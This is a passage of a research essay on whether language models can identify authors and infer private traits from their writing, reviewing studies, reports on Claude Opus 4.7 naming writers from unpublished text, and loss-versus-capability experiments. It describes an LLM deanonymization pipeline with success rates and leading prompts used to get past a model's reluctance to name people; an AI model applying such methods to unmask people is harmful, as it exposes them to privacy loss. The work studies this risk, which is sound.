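Naming can also look abrupt for a purely mathematical reason. Suppose that N authors are equally likely, and that a text provides E bits of evidence for its true author, which means that the text is 2ᴱ times as probable if that person wrote it as it is on average for the others. The probability that a good predictor gives to the true author is then

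$$P(\text{author}\mid\text{text})=\frac{2^{E}}{2^{E}+N-1}$$

With a million authors and a text of 400 tokens, small improvements in the evidence a model extracts have these effects:

| Evidence per token (bits) | Total evidence (bits) | Probability of the true author |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 12 | 0.4% |
| 0.04 | 16 | 6% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 51% |
| 0.06 | 24 | 94% |

Between the first row and the last, the model goes from almost never naming the author to nearly always doing so, while the evidence rises by only 0.03 bits per token. Even if all of that added evidence lowered the loss, a loss of 3 bits per token would fall by only 1%. The model in the first row could also recognise authors from longer texts, since at 0.03 bits per token it would reach 20 bits after about 670 tokens. Recording how much text a model needs would therefore show gradual progress that a test on fixed-length passages can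 miss.

### Private traits in Reddit comments

The best-known measurements of how trait inference changes with model size come from Reddit profiles that Staab and colleagues labelled in 2023. Meta's Llama 2 got 51% of the attributes right on its first guess with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion, so the larger model made about 30% fewer errors. GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published, got 85.5% right.

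These scores don't suggest a threshold, since the smallest model was already right about half the time. Guessing helped on some attributes, though. About a quarter of the labels were for the writer's sex, and random guessing between male and female would get half of those right. GPT-4's scores ranged from 62.5% for income and 67.8% for education to 92.7% for place of birth and 97.8% for sex. Its 86.2% for location is more impressive than its score for sex, because it had to come up with a place rather than choose between two options.

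The researchers also rated how hard each attribute was for a person to infer, using five levels. GPT-4 did better at the fourth level than at the third. Labels at the fourth level often required a web search, for example to find out where a particular local drink is consumed, but less reasoning than those at the third. A model that has stored many obscure facts has an advantage on such clues, so guessing someone's location may depend on model size much as answering factual questions does.

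To check whether GPT-4 might have recognised the comments from its training data instead of inferring anything, Staab and colleagues gave several models the beginnings of 720 comments and asked them to continue. The models reproduced a few well-known jokes and web addresses but showed no other sign of having memorised the comments. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 1,900 Twitter profiles with the author's sex already recorded, to address the concern that the Reddit labels were only human guesses. GPT-4 identified the author's sex correctly 90.2% of the time. The best specialised system in a 2018 competition had scored 82.2%, on a different sample of the same kind.

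Still, these results can't show whether trait inference improves at the same rate as average loss. The paper reports no losses, and GPT-4 differs from Llama 2 in its training text and later tuning, as well as in how well it predicts text. The weaker models also often didn't answer in the requested format. The researchers repaired those answers, but some of the gap between the models may still reflect how well they followed the prompt.

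### Controlled tests of authorship

Novels make a cleaner test because their authors are known. Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, took 81 English novels by 27 authors, written between 1839 and 1937, and cut them into single sentences of 20 to 50 words. They fine-tuned four sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to name the author of a sentence. They held out one novel by each author from fine-tuning to test whether the models had learned the author's style or only the particular books.

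Accuracy rose with model size, but by less for each added parameter. The two largest models, Llama 3 and Flan-T5 XL, were right on more than half of the test sentences. On the novels kept out of fine-tuning, they were about 6.5 times as accurate as random guessing, so even one sentence contains some evidence of who wrote it.

Before fine-tuning, when the researchers asked each model who wrote a sentence, Llama 3 named the right author 33% of the time, while Flan-T5 XL did so for only one sentence out of several thousand. Llama 3 did better on famous authors, with a correlation of 0.65 between its accuracy and the length of the author's Wikipedia page. It was right on 88% of sentences by Charles Dickens but only 1.3% of those by Marie Corelli, a bestselling novelist of the 1890s whom few people now read. After fine-tuning on 1,080 of her sentences, its accuracy rose to 62% on Corelli but fell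 to 44% on Dickens.

The model could learn to recognise Corelli from a modest amount of labelled text, so its low score on her before fine-tuning wasn't due to a lack of capacity. Hicke and Mimno think Llama 3 had memorised many of the famous novels, which would make the 33% a poor guide to how often it could name the author of a new text.

A second set of 30 novels allows a comparison of broad and narrow inference on the same sentences. Without fine-tuning, Flan-T5 XL chose the right genre from a list of five for 44% of the sentences, more than twice the rate of random guessing, but named the right author for only 0.2%. Llama 3 scored 57% on genre and 42% on author. The author question was harder because it came without a list of options, but Flan-T5 XL's results still show that a model can be fairly good at recognising genre while being almost unable to name authors.

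*One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing scale within one model family. In its method, a chat model first rewrites every text in a neutral style. The researchers then give a base model the neutral and original versions of a text by one candidate author, followed by the neutral version of the disputed text, and measure the model's loss on the disputed original. The method picks the candidate whose example lowers the loss most. Because the neutral version of the disputed text already supplies most of the content, the example should help mainly with style.

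They applied the method to standard test sets of company emails and fiction. Accuracy for two sizes each of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama was as follows:

| Test set | Gemma 1B | Gemma 4B | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company emails, 2011 | 24% | 24% | 23% | 21% |
| Fiction, 2012 | 33% | 61% | 44% | 71% |
| Fan fiction, 2018 | 46% | 63% | 52% | 70% |
| Fan fiction, 2019 | 70% | 84% | 72% | 89% |

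Larger models did much better on fiction and no better on emails. Miralles-González and colleagues attribute the email result to errors and other irregularities in the data. The emails may also contain too little evidence about who wrote them for a better model to improve on the result. With only two model sizes per family, the experiment can't show whether improvement is gradual or abrupt. The paper also does not report the models' losses on general text.

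These models also had an example of each candidate's writing, so they did not need prior information about the candidates. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) tested three models with only anonymous labels for the candidates, without names or writing examples. The best, a version of Gemma, scored 43.3% with three candidates and 8.0% with fifteen, compared with 33.3% and 6.7% for random guessing. Even a model that recognizes style well can't attribute a text to someone it has no information about.

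### Claude Opus 4.7 and unpublished writing

In April 2026, several writers reported that Claude Opus 4.7, a new chat model from Anthropic, could name them from text they had never published. Kelsey Piper described the best-known case in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument. She gave the model 125 words from a draft column about the Ukrainian television series *Servant of the People*, and it named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Google's Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. Piper used a private mode without stored memory, and she got the same result through the API, as did a friend on his own computer.

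Opus 4.7 also named Piper from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to identify her. The previous version, Opus 4.6, had attributed the film review to someone else. According to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), Opus 4.7 was the first model to get all of Piper's tests right, though ChatGPT also named her from the review and the essay. The essay described competitive debating, which she had mentioned elsewhere, so the models may have identified her from its subject.

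Megan McArdle, a Washington Post columnist, gave the model shorter and shorter passages to find out how few words it needed to identify her. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* quotes her as saying that it needed 1,441 words of a romance novel she had begun almost 20 years earlier, 1,132 of a science fiction novel, and as few as 124 of a eulogy for her mother. If identification requires a fixed amount of evidence, the 124-word passage supplied about 12 times as much per word as the romance. She had removed the most specific biographical details from the eulogy, but others may have remained. Both journalists publish mostly non-fiction, and the model needed far more text to recognise either of them from a novel than from non-fiction.

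Patrick Stevens is much less widely read. In *Claude knows who you are*, he tested the model on two new paragraphs about a jiu-jitsu move, a subject on which he had published almost nothing, and it reliably named him. His prompt was leading, though, because it told the model that it had already identified him several times and had shown impressive skill at the task. The prompt alone did not produce his name, so the paragraphs must have contributed something. Some people who tried his prompt had to press the model before it would answer.

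Other attempts were less consistent. One person got four correct identifications and four failures, and thought that the successes reflected familiar subjects more than style. When a reader of Piper's article tried it, the model first named writers listed in the reader's stored preferences, and named Piper only after the reader deleted the list. Style is also hard to separate from subject. In *Ask an LLM*, Carrigan showed the earlier Opus 4.5 an unpublished page of sociology, and the model's list of clues included a citation of the sociologist Margaret Archer and her terminology. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and Piper found that Claude's reasons for naming her were often nonsense.

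None of these tests measures how often the model is right about ordinary people. The writers were self-selected, and nearly all had published a great deal under their own names. When Piper tried passages by friends who had not, the model failed to identify the writers. For one friend, it wrongly guessed Piper and another member of the same online chat group. Piper thinks that friends pick up one another's habits, but one of her readers suggested that the model names her too readily because she is known for asking models to guess authors. A model that guesses certain names too often would be right about those people more often than its skill at identifying authors would explain. Hicke and Mimno saw a similar bias in their experiments, where models attributed most of the sentences they got wrong to two or three authors. To rule this out, Piper would have to test the model on many similar passages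 by other people and count how often it named her.

### What could cause a jump between versions

One possible explanation is that Opus 4.7 has a lower loss than Opus 4.6. A better predictor would extract more evidence from the same words, and the evidence table shows how a small gain could be enough to recognize an author the weaker model missed. If this explanation is right, recognition should improve for most authors at once, and Opus 4.6 should succeed on longer passages by the same people.

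The newer model may instead have been trained on more text by Piper, or on the same text more often. The contrast between Dickens and Corelli shows how much familiarity with an author can matter when the model stays the same. If familiarity explains the newer model's improvement, the gain should be largest for people who published a lot between the two versions' training cutoffs and small for writers who stopped publishing years ago.

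Anthropic may also have changed its post-training, the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training affects whether a model will name people, how long it reasons first and how readily it guesses. Stevens found that Claude often treats the task as impossible, and Piper needed a longer prompt to stop it refusing to identify a college applicant. The online writer Kaj Sotala reported that Opus 4.7 identified him from unpublished fiction without any hints, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.6 had done something similar only with hints and more discussion. The older model may therefore have had some of the ability already. Sotala also found that Opus 4.7 gave his name when he had asked only about the writer's native language.

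A greater willingness to answer can't explain everything, since Opus 4.6 did guess who wrote the film review but gave the wrong name. It could have failed because it reasoned less or because it knew less about Piper, and one wrong answer doesn't show which. More than one of these changes could also have happened at once.

A loss figure for each version would help, but none of the reports includes one. Chat users see the model's answer but not the probabilities behind it, and the writers recorded names and passage lengths. Anthropic could measure the loss of both base models, but it would have to use the same text for both and allow for any difference in how the models split words into tokens. The loss of the finished chat models would be less informative, because post-training changes the probabilities a model gives to ordinary prose and can do so without changing what the model knows about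 an author.

### A test within one family of base models

A proper test would use base models of many sizes trained on the same tokens. Pythia is a good candidate because its training text is public, so researchers can count how many documents each author contributed. They could choose several hundred authors with about 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 documents each, and collect writing that each published after the training text was assembled. Authors who do not appear in the training text would serve as controls.

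For each model, the researchers would measure the average loss on a fixed collection of general text, and then append the words "comment by" to each passage, as janus did with GPT-4. They would record the probability the model gave to the author's name, both after the author's own passage and after passages of the same length by other people on the same subject. The ratio between the two, in bits, measures the evidence the model took from the author's own writing, and it removes most of the advantage of names the model guesses often. By this measure, Beth Barnes's comment gave GPT-4 about 10 bits of evidence for her name, although a test that counted only correct first guesses would have scored it as a failure.

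The researchers would then plot the evidence, and the accuracy of guesses about age and genre, against the average loss, separately for each group of authors. If narrow inference improves along with the loss, the evidence should rise steadily from the smallest models up. If it lags, the evidence for authors with ten documents should stay near zero at sizes where genre and age are already easy to infer. If the change is abrupt, it should appear at about the same loss in several training runs with different random seeds.

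Two more comparisons would isolate the other explanations for the Opus result. Retraining a model of the same size without some of an author's documents would show how much recognition depends on having seen that person's writing. Testing one base model before and after post-training would show how much of the difference comes from tuning alone. The researchers would need to measure the name's probability in the byline test and also ask the tuned model directly, since it may refuse to name an author but still give the name a high probability.

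## Models with the same loss but different ability to infer

That test would plot author recognition against average loss, which makes most sense if models with the same loss have roughly the same abilities. The objection's third premise, that a tiny rise in loss reduces useful ability only a tiny amount, relies on the same idea. The multiplication example showed that this assumption can fail in principle. Several experiments have compared real trained models with nearly equal losses.

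### Evidence for the premise

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) state a strong form of the premise in *Small-Scale Experiments*: models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity. They rely on this to compare model designs by loss alone. They take it from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that it held across changes in model size, architecture, training settings and even tokenization.

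*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern. It plots average accuracy on five tests of reading and common sense against loss on held-out text, and models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, all fall on one curve.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares five groups of models. Within each group, the models have the same design, size and amount of training text, and differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's parameters small. Models with lower loss usually did better on later tasks. But some models with similar losses performed differently, and in three of the five groups, some models did worse than others with higher loss.

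So average loss is a good guide to average performance on broad tests, with exceptions. This supports the third premise only weakly, because an ability that few test questions require could disappear without changing the curve. Researchers have to know which inference to test for to find that it is missing.

### Training with and without labels

Higuchi and colleagues used artificial strings whose grammars they knew. Each string starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with two or three new symbols, more rules replace each of those, and this continues for five levels. Each level has two sets of rules, and a string uses only one of them. These five choices make up the grammar that a model has to infer.

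The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on the strings alone. They trained others on strings preceded by labels naming the rule sets for the first level, the first three levels or all five. Half the training strings had blanks in place of the labels, so every model also practised on unlabelled strings. The labels did not count towards the loss.

These models did not differ significantly in average loss on unlabelled test strings. They were also equally well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they assigned were equally close to how often they were right.

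Higuchi and colleagues then tested whether each model had inferred the grammar. They trained linear classifiers to read the rule choices from the model's internal state after a given number of symbols. After five symbols, the classifiers did clearly better than chance on the model trained without labels, but only about as well as chance on the models trained with three or five labels. This gap had mostly closed after 50 to 100 symbols.

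In another test, each model received the beginning of a string and had to finish it. A completion counted as correct if the rules could have produced the whole string. The percentage of correct completions depended heavily on the length of the prompt:

| Labels in training | 1 symbol | 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
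| First level | 20.0% | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| First three levels | 0.0% | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five levels | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Given five symbols, the model trained without labels succeeded 80% of the time, while the model trained with all five labels never succeeded. The two models performed about the same when given 25 symbols. They would have looked equally good if compared only by average loss or only on long prompts.

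### Why the loss was the same

Higuchi and colleagues explain the result with the averaging formula, in which a prediction combines a posterior over grammars with what each grammar would produce next. A model that often sees the labels gets plenty of practice at predicting what a known grammar will produce, but less at inferring the grammar. On a short prompt, it infers the grammar poorly, which makes its completion worse. On a long prompt, the grammar is easy to infer, and the model benefits from having learned each grammar's rules more thoroughly. They suggest that these effects balance out in the average loss.

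An average over positions can hide this kind of weakness. The strings are about 100 symbols long if rules with two and three symbols are equally common. If a model lost an extra 0.2 bits on each of the first five symbols, its average loss would rise by only 0.01 bits per symbol. In a document of 1,000 tokens, the same extra loss would add 0.001 bits per token. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that a model's average loss on a text can come arbitrarily close to zero even though the model makes a confident mistake on it.

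But Higuchi and colleagues also measured the loss separately at five positions in the string, and it was nearly identical across models at each one, so averaging over positions didn't hide the difference. At position 5, about where the shortest successful prompts end, the loss was 0.8867 for three of the models and 0.8866 for the one trained with all five labels. The largest difference at any position was 0.0005. If the labels had made models worse early in a string and better later, the loss should have been higher at early positions and lower at late ones. The explanation Higuchi and colleagues give works only if the two effects cancel almost exactly at every position.

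The size of the collapse makes this more puzzling. Finishing a string from a five-symbol prompt takes about 95 more symbols, and a single illegal symbol makes the completion fail. A success rate of 81% therefore means an error rate of about 0.2% per symbol, and a success rate of 7.2% means about 2.7%. If a model gave illegal symbols a probability of 2.7% on ordinary test strings, its loss would rise by about 50 times the largest difference that the researchers measured. The completions must have gone wrong in some way that doesn't show up on ordinary test strings.

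One possible explanation is that the models always chose the most probable next symbol. Suppose one model gives two legal symbols probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, and another reverses them. Their losses differ by about 0.00001 bits on average, but they choose different symbols every time, and one of those choices may lead to a long continuation that neither model has learned to handle. The 20.0% score in the table's first column hints at this. The paper reports it as 20% plus or minus 40%, which is what five repetitions would produce if one got every prompt right and the other four got none. That split would be surprising if the models had sampled symbols according to their probabilities.

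The prompts may also have differed from the training strings. As the paper defines the test, the researchers drew prompts from a merged grammar that allows both sets of rules at every level, so some prompts could have mixed rules that never occurred together in training. They scored the completions against the same merged grammar, so a model could pick the wrong one of the 32 grammars and still get a perfect score. This makes it harder to attribute the collapse to a wrong guess about the grammar.

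The experiment is still good evidence that models with the same loss can differ in ability, and the classifiers provide separate evidence that the labelled models were slower to infer the grammar. The experiment is weaker evidence that the slow inference caused the failed completions.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that several groups found average perplexity on long texts to be a poor guide to how well models understood them. LongPPL, a partial remedy, averages the loss only over tokens whose prediction depends on the distant context, and it tracks performance much better. Averaging only over tokens that depend on who is writing would be a fairer test of the objection than the ordinary loss. But even a narrower average might not have shown the difference at position 5 of the grammar strings.

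### Web addresses in real training text

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used labels in ordinary pretraining. They trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text. For one model, they put the website's address, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before each document during the first 90% of training. They left out the addresses for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

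This model had a perplexity of 13.3 on held-out text, compared with 13.2 for a model that never saw addresses, but it averaged 56.7% on ten sets of test questions, one point more than that model. Another model, trained on 240 billion tokens without addresses, also averaged 56.7%, with a perplexity of 12.9. The difference between 13.3 and 12.9 is about 0.04 bits per token, or 1.2% of the loss, which is similar to the reduction in loss from knowing the author in the Reddit experiments. Two models can therefore differ in loss by about that much and do equally well on broad tests.

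The one-point gain is somewhat uncertain, partly because Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. They repeated the last tenth of the standard training on three different samples of text, and the average score varied by only about 0.1 points. But all three repetitions shared the first nine tenths, so two complete runs would probably differ by more. The gain was also uneven. Scores rose by 5.2 points on one set of science questions and fell slightly on three other sets.

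When Gao and colleagues left out the final stage and showed the model addresses throughout, its average score on questions without an address fell to 50.3%. On common-sense questions it scored 37.2%, compared with 64.8% for the standard model. The model had evidently come to depend on the addresses. This resembles the result with the grammars, but the researchers report only test scores for this version, so its loss may also have risen.

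They also showed that a single model's ability can depend on where a text appears to come from. With no worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses answered 54.7% of the common-sense questions correctly. Putting the address of a trivia website before each question raised this to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. The network did not change between these tests, so its loss on any fixed text was also the same.

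Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, looked for the effect of prompt length in real text. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and for one model they put the full web address before 90% of the documents. With five worked examples in the prompt, this model averaged 47.8% on nine tests, compared with 46.7% for the standard model. With no examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. As in the grammar experiment, labels in training helped only on longer prompts, but here they did no harm on short ones. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain from the method Gao's team had used, perhaps because their training text and testing program were different.

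Labels do lower the loss when they are also available at test time. In *MAPLE* (2026), models given region labels in both training and testing had the lowest perplexity on text from their own continent. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose developers put labels for content type, language, domain and source in front of each training example. If such labels make a model worse at inferring things from short unlabelled text, its developers won't necessarily see this in the average loss.

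### From grammars to named people

An experiment on real authors suggests the opposite of the experiment on grammars. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to use a model's internal state, after it had read at most 100 tokens of a Guardian article, to identify which of 13 journalists wrote it. They compared a standard model with models that had seen web addresses or other labels in training. Accuracy was lowest for the standard model and highest for the models trained with web addresses or detailed descriptions of topic and genre.

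The labels therefore seem to have made authors easier to recognise. The test was easy, though, and in the later layers the classifiers identified the author every time. The reported differences between models come from an intermediate layer, which the researchers chose because such layers preserve information without becoming too specialised. The result shows where in the network the information is available, but it doesn't show which model would be better at naming someone. The articles' subjects may also have helped the classifiers identify the journalists.

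Fan and colleagues found no clear relationship between training loss and test scores either. Adding only the last part of a web address, which often summarises the page, lowered the training loss almost as fast as adding the whole address. But the average test score was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the standard model and 47.7% for the model given the whole address. The model could reduce its loss by copying words from the address without learning much that was useful elsewhere.

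A grammar label in Higuchi's experiment is a broad latent variable, since each value applies to half of all strings. Named authors affect far fewer documents, so the average loss is an even weaker indicator of whether a model can recognise them. This supports the objector, because two models with nearly the same loss could differ greatly in how well they identify people. It also means that developers can't use the loss to check whether they have weakened that ability.

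The effect on useful ability is harder to predict. Every symbol in an artificial string depends on the rules, so a model that can't work out the rules may have trouble finishing the string. Few everyday tasks depend that heavily on knowing who the writer is. A model can summarise an email or correct its grammar without knowing who sent it. Exceptions include continuing an author's unfinished essay in their style and attributing an unsigned quotation. A model could lose much of its skill at such tasks while its average loss hardly changed.

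The labelled models also still inferred the grammar once they had processed enough of the string. If training similarly delayed the recognition of authors, it would protect someone who posted one short comment, but not someone whose posts over several months were available to the model.

Real training text already contains such labels, because many articles have a byline at the top and forums usually print a username above each post. A model that sees the name first has less to infer from the text, but it can also learn how that person writes. The grammar experiment suggests that moving or deleting these names could change how much text a model needs to recognise an author, with little effect on the loss. The Guardian experiment suggests that labels might make recognition easier. No published experiment seems to vary authors' names in the training text and measure both recognition and loss.

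## Whether narrow inferences are built from broad ones

In the objection, recognising a person is a separate ability that developers could remove without changing the rest of the model. One reply is that much of this ability isn't separate. To predict ordinary text, a model has to recognise dialects, professions and subjects, and a few of these inferences may be enough to identify one person. The narrow inference would then have almost no loss share of its own, because the broad ones would already provide nearly all of its predictive benefit. The objection's first premise would be true, but there would be very little that developers could remove separately.

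### Twenty bits from ordinary traits

Suppose a forum has a million members, and one member's posts reveal that the author lives in Ireland, writes Irish English, works as a nurse, is in their fifties and keeps bees. If a fraction *p* of the members share a trait, learning that the author has it gives −log₂ *p* bits about who the author is. With the invented shares below, the five traits add up to 28.6 bits, but identifying one member out of a million takes only 19.9.

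Simple addition counts some of the evidence twice, though. Most members in Ireland write Irish English, so the dialect adds little once the country is known. The correct sum uses each trait's share among the people who have all the earlier ones:

$$\log_2\frac{1}{P(t_1,\ldots,t_5)}=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\log_2\frac{1}{P(t_i\mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})}$$

| Trait | Share of all members | Bits alone | Share of those still matching | Bits added | Members left |
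|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Ireland | 2% | 5.64 | 2% | 5.64 | 20,000 |
| Writes Irish English | 2.5% | 5.32 | 80% | 0.32 | 16,000 |
| Works as a nurse | 1% | 6.64 | 1% | 6.64 | 160 |
| Is in their fifties | 10% | 3.32 | 20% | 2.32 | 32 |
| Keeps bees | 0.5% | 7.64 | 3.1% | 5.00 | 1 |

The overlap removes nearly 9 bits, but the traits together still single out one person, even though the rarest of them applies to 5,000 members. Unusual combinations can also provide more information than the total from each trait alone. If only one in 1,000 members in Japan writes in Irish English, the dialect adds 10 bits for someone who lives there, almost twice what it provides alone.

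These shares are exact counts, so we know that nobody else on the forum matches. If we knew only that one person in a million has this combination, we would expect about one other match, with a 37% chance of none. Each further bit halves the expected number of other matches, so three more bits raise the chance of no other match to 88%. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Latanya Sweeney that fits this arithmetic: zip code, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87% of the US population. Taking round figures of 30,000 zip codes, 80 years of birth dates and 250 million people, the three facts provide about 31 bits, roughly 3 more than the 28 needed to pick out one person.

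A model's guesses about traits are also uncertain. If its guess about each of the five traits has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all five are right only about a third of the time. A longer text makes each guess more certain and reveals extra traits, which can make up for a wrong guess.

An author's identity adds little to prediction beyond what their traits already provide. Inferring that the author is a nurse and a beekeeper makes "ward" and "hive" more likely. Working out that only one forum member is an Irish nurse in their fifties who keeps bees hardly changes either probability. Knowing the identity helps with the few words particular to that person, such as a name or a street. A predictor that kept the traits but discarded the identity would therefore have almost the same loss, but anyone who could read its guesses about the traits could still work out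 who the author was.

### Matching traits to real accounts

Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models can identify people in this way. Their sample was 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames, web addresses and other direct identifiers. It left in institutions, demographics, interests and technical skills, each of which the researchers considered too broad to identify anyone on its own. An AI agent with web search then named 226 of the 338 users correctly (67%) and got 25 wrong. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

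They also ran the agent on published interviews in which 33 scientists discussed their work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details from the interviews. The researchers checked the agent's answers manually and judged that it had identified nine scientists correctly and two incorrectly. In the remaining cases, it refused or gave no answer.

With a search engine involved, it is hard to tell how much the language model contributes. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a system with four stages that they could test separately:

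1. A language model extracts traits from everything an account has posted.
2. A search compares embeddings of whole profiles and produces a shortlist of similar candidates.
3. A reasoning model compares the shortlisted profiles and chooses one, or none.
4. A confidence score determines whether the system returns the match or abstains.

They measured its success by precision, the share of returned matches that are correct, and recall, the share of possible correct matches that it returns. In one test, they searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for matches to 987 LinkedIn profiles. In another, they split Reddit users' comment histories into an earlier and a later part, discarded a year of comments in between, and tried to match 5,000 earlier parts to 10,000 later ones. For comparison, they adapted a 2008 method that had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It compares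 lists of attributes and gives more weight to rare ones.

| Method | LinkedIn to Hacker News: recall at 90% precision | At 99% precision | Reddit halves: recall at 90% precision | At 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted 2008 method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extraction and search | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| With reasoning over the shortlist | 54.2% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 20.3% |
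| With matches also ranked against one another | – | – | 67.3% | 38.4% |

Reasoning helped the LinkedIn test most at 99% precision, where recall rose tenfold. The reasoning model also supplied the confidence score in that test, so part of the gain came from better judgement about which matches to trust. In the Reddit test, the corresponding gain came from the last step, in which a model compared proposed matches in pairs and picked the more plausible one. The search alone put the right person among the top 15 of 10,000 candidates about 80% of the time.

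A third test comes closest to the arithmetic of the nurse example. Lermen and colleagues studied 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films both in one large forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. They tried to match each user's two sets of posts using only the film reviews. Many people have seen any given film, so one film does little to identify someone. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users who mentioned one film in both places, 8.4% for two to four films, 23.2% for five to nine, and 48.1% for ten or more. Users with more films in common had usually written more too, so the system also had more opinions and turns of phrase to compare.

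Larger pools made matching harder, but only gradually. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. A pool ten times larger requires 3.3 more bits of evidence, and this reduced recall by about nine percentage points. If the trend continued, recall would be about 45% with a million candidates.

A less secure result is Lermen and colleagues' estimate that the system would still find about 9% of matches at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had an account to be matched to. To reach that precision, the system could return a wrong match for no more than about one in a million people without an account. The researchers tested 5,000 such people, far too few to measure an error rate that low.

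The recall figures are probably too high for people who try to stay anonymous. Someone who links their forum account to their LinkedIn page may also share more personal details elsewhere, and two halves of one account are more alike than a person's main account and a secret one. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that precision should generalize better, because they see no reason a cautious system would make more wrong guesses about ordinary users.

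The system relied much more on what people wrote about than on how they wrote. For the Reddit halves, the researchers told the model to leave out general features of style, such as a sarcastic tone, and to look for lasting details such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby. The system's stages of summarising, searching and comparing are also ordinary uses of a language model. A developer could remove a model's ability to recognise individual authors without removing its ability to do any of these.

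However, the system received its candidates from a database. The tests show that broad traits can identify people when combined, but not that a model combines them internally when it predicts the next token.

### Skills that depend on simpler skills

The quantization model treats skills as independent. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) dropped that assumption and studied skills built from simpler ones. They used small networks and the odd-or-even tasks from the earlier work on quanta. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to determine whether a particular set of four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. In a composite task, it had to do the same for all 16 bits.

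When the training data contained both the simple tasks and the composite task, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples, but none of 40 did when the data contained only the composite task. The networks probably learned to solve the four simple tasks first and then combined the four answers, which is much easier than learning a rule about 16 bits at once.

If naming an author works similarly, a model may have to learn to recognise dialects and professions before it can recognise people. But the task exaggerates how much the narrow skill depends on the broad ones. Someone who knows 15 of the 16 bits still has only a 50% chance of guessing the answer, no better than someone who knows none. By contrast, each trait of an author rules out some candidates, and a model could also learn one author's favourite phrase without learning anything else about them. Michaud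 and colleagues themselves call the task fairly contrived, and note that a self-driving car doesn't have to be trained on a broad collection of text.

The objector can also point out that, although the composite skill needed the simple ones, nothing in the experiment suggests the reverse. Even if recognising gwern requires recognising essayists who write about statistics, a model could still recognise such essayists without recognising gwern.

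Removing a skill after training raises a separate problem, because the network may not store it in one place. Michaud and colleagues trained other networks on two composite tasks, each with its own three simple tasks, and tried to keep one skill and delete the other. They ranked neurons by how much the loss on the wanted task changed without them, deleted the least important, and briefly retrained the network on the wanted task. In many networks, the unwanted skill partly returned even after they had deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skill. In others, which differed only in size or random starting values, it did not return.

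Removal became more reliable when the researchers trained the networks further on the wanted task while penalising large weights, which pushed whole groups of weights towards zero. After that, they could not recover the unwanted skill, however many neurons they deleted. The two skills had been entangled because nothing in the original training led the network to separate them, not because one depended on the other.

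The researchers saw something similar when they tried to reduce Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, to a Python specialist. After enough retraining, deleting random parts worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python. By the time the targeted version had regained the original loss of about 1.9 bits per token, the random version had almost the same loss. This suggests that the model has no distinct set of parts for Python, but the targeting was also imprecise. The researchers used a shortcut to estimate each part's importance, and its estimates correlated well with the true effects for neurons (0.80) but hardly at all for the dimensions of the channel that carries information between layers (0.05). They also didn't check whether the reduced models had lost their other skills.

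Other work has found skills that are easier to locate. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 neurons in the larger Llama 3.1 8B accounted for nearly all of its preference for a singular or plural verb in simple test sentences. In another task, the model was given a city and had to identify its state, then name the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing their activity changed the answer.

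The second task resembles naming someone from their traits, because the model has to combine one fact with another that it has stored. It shows that a real language model can do this internally, and is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to find and disable such a combination. But the neurons that matter for one question may matter for many others, so disabling them could still do wider damage.

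### Authors and users inside the network

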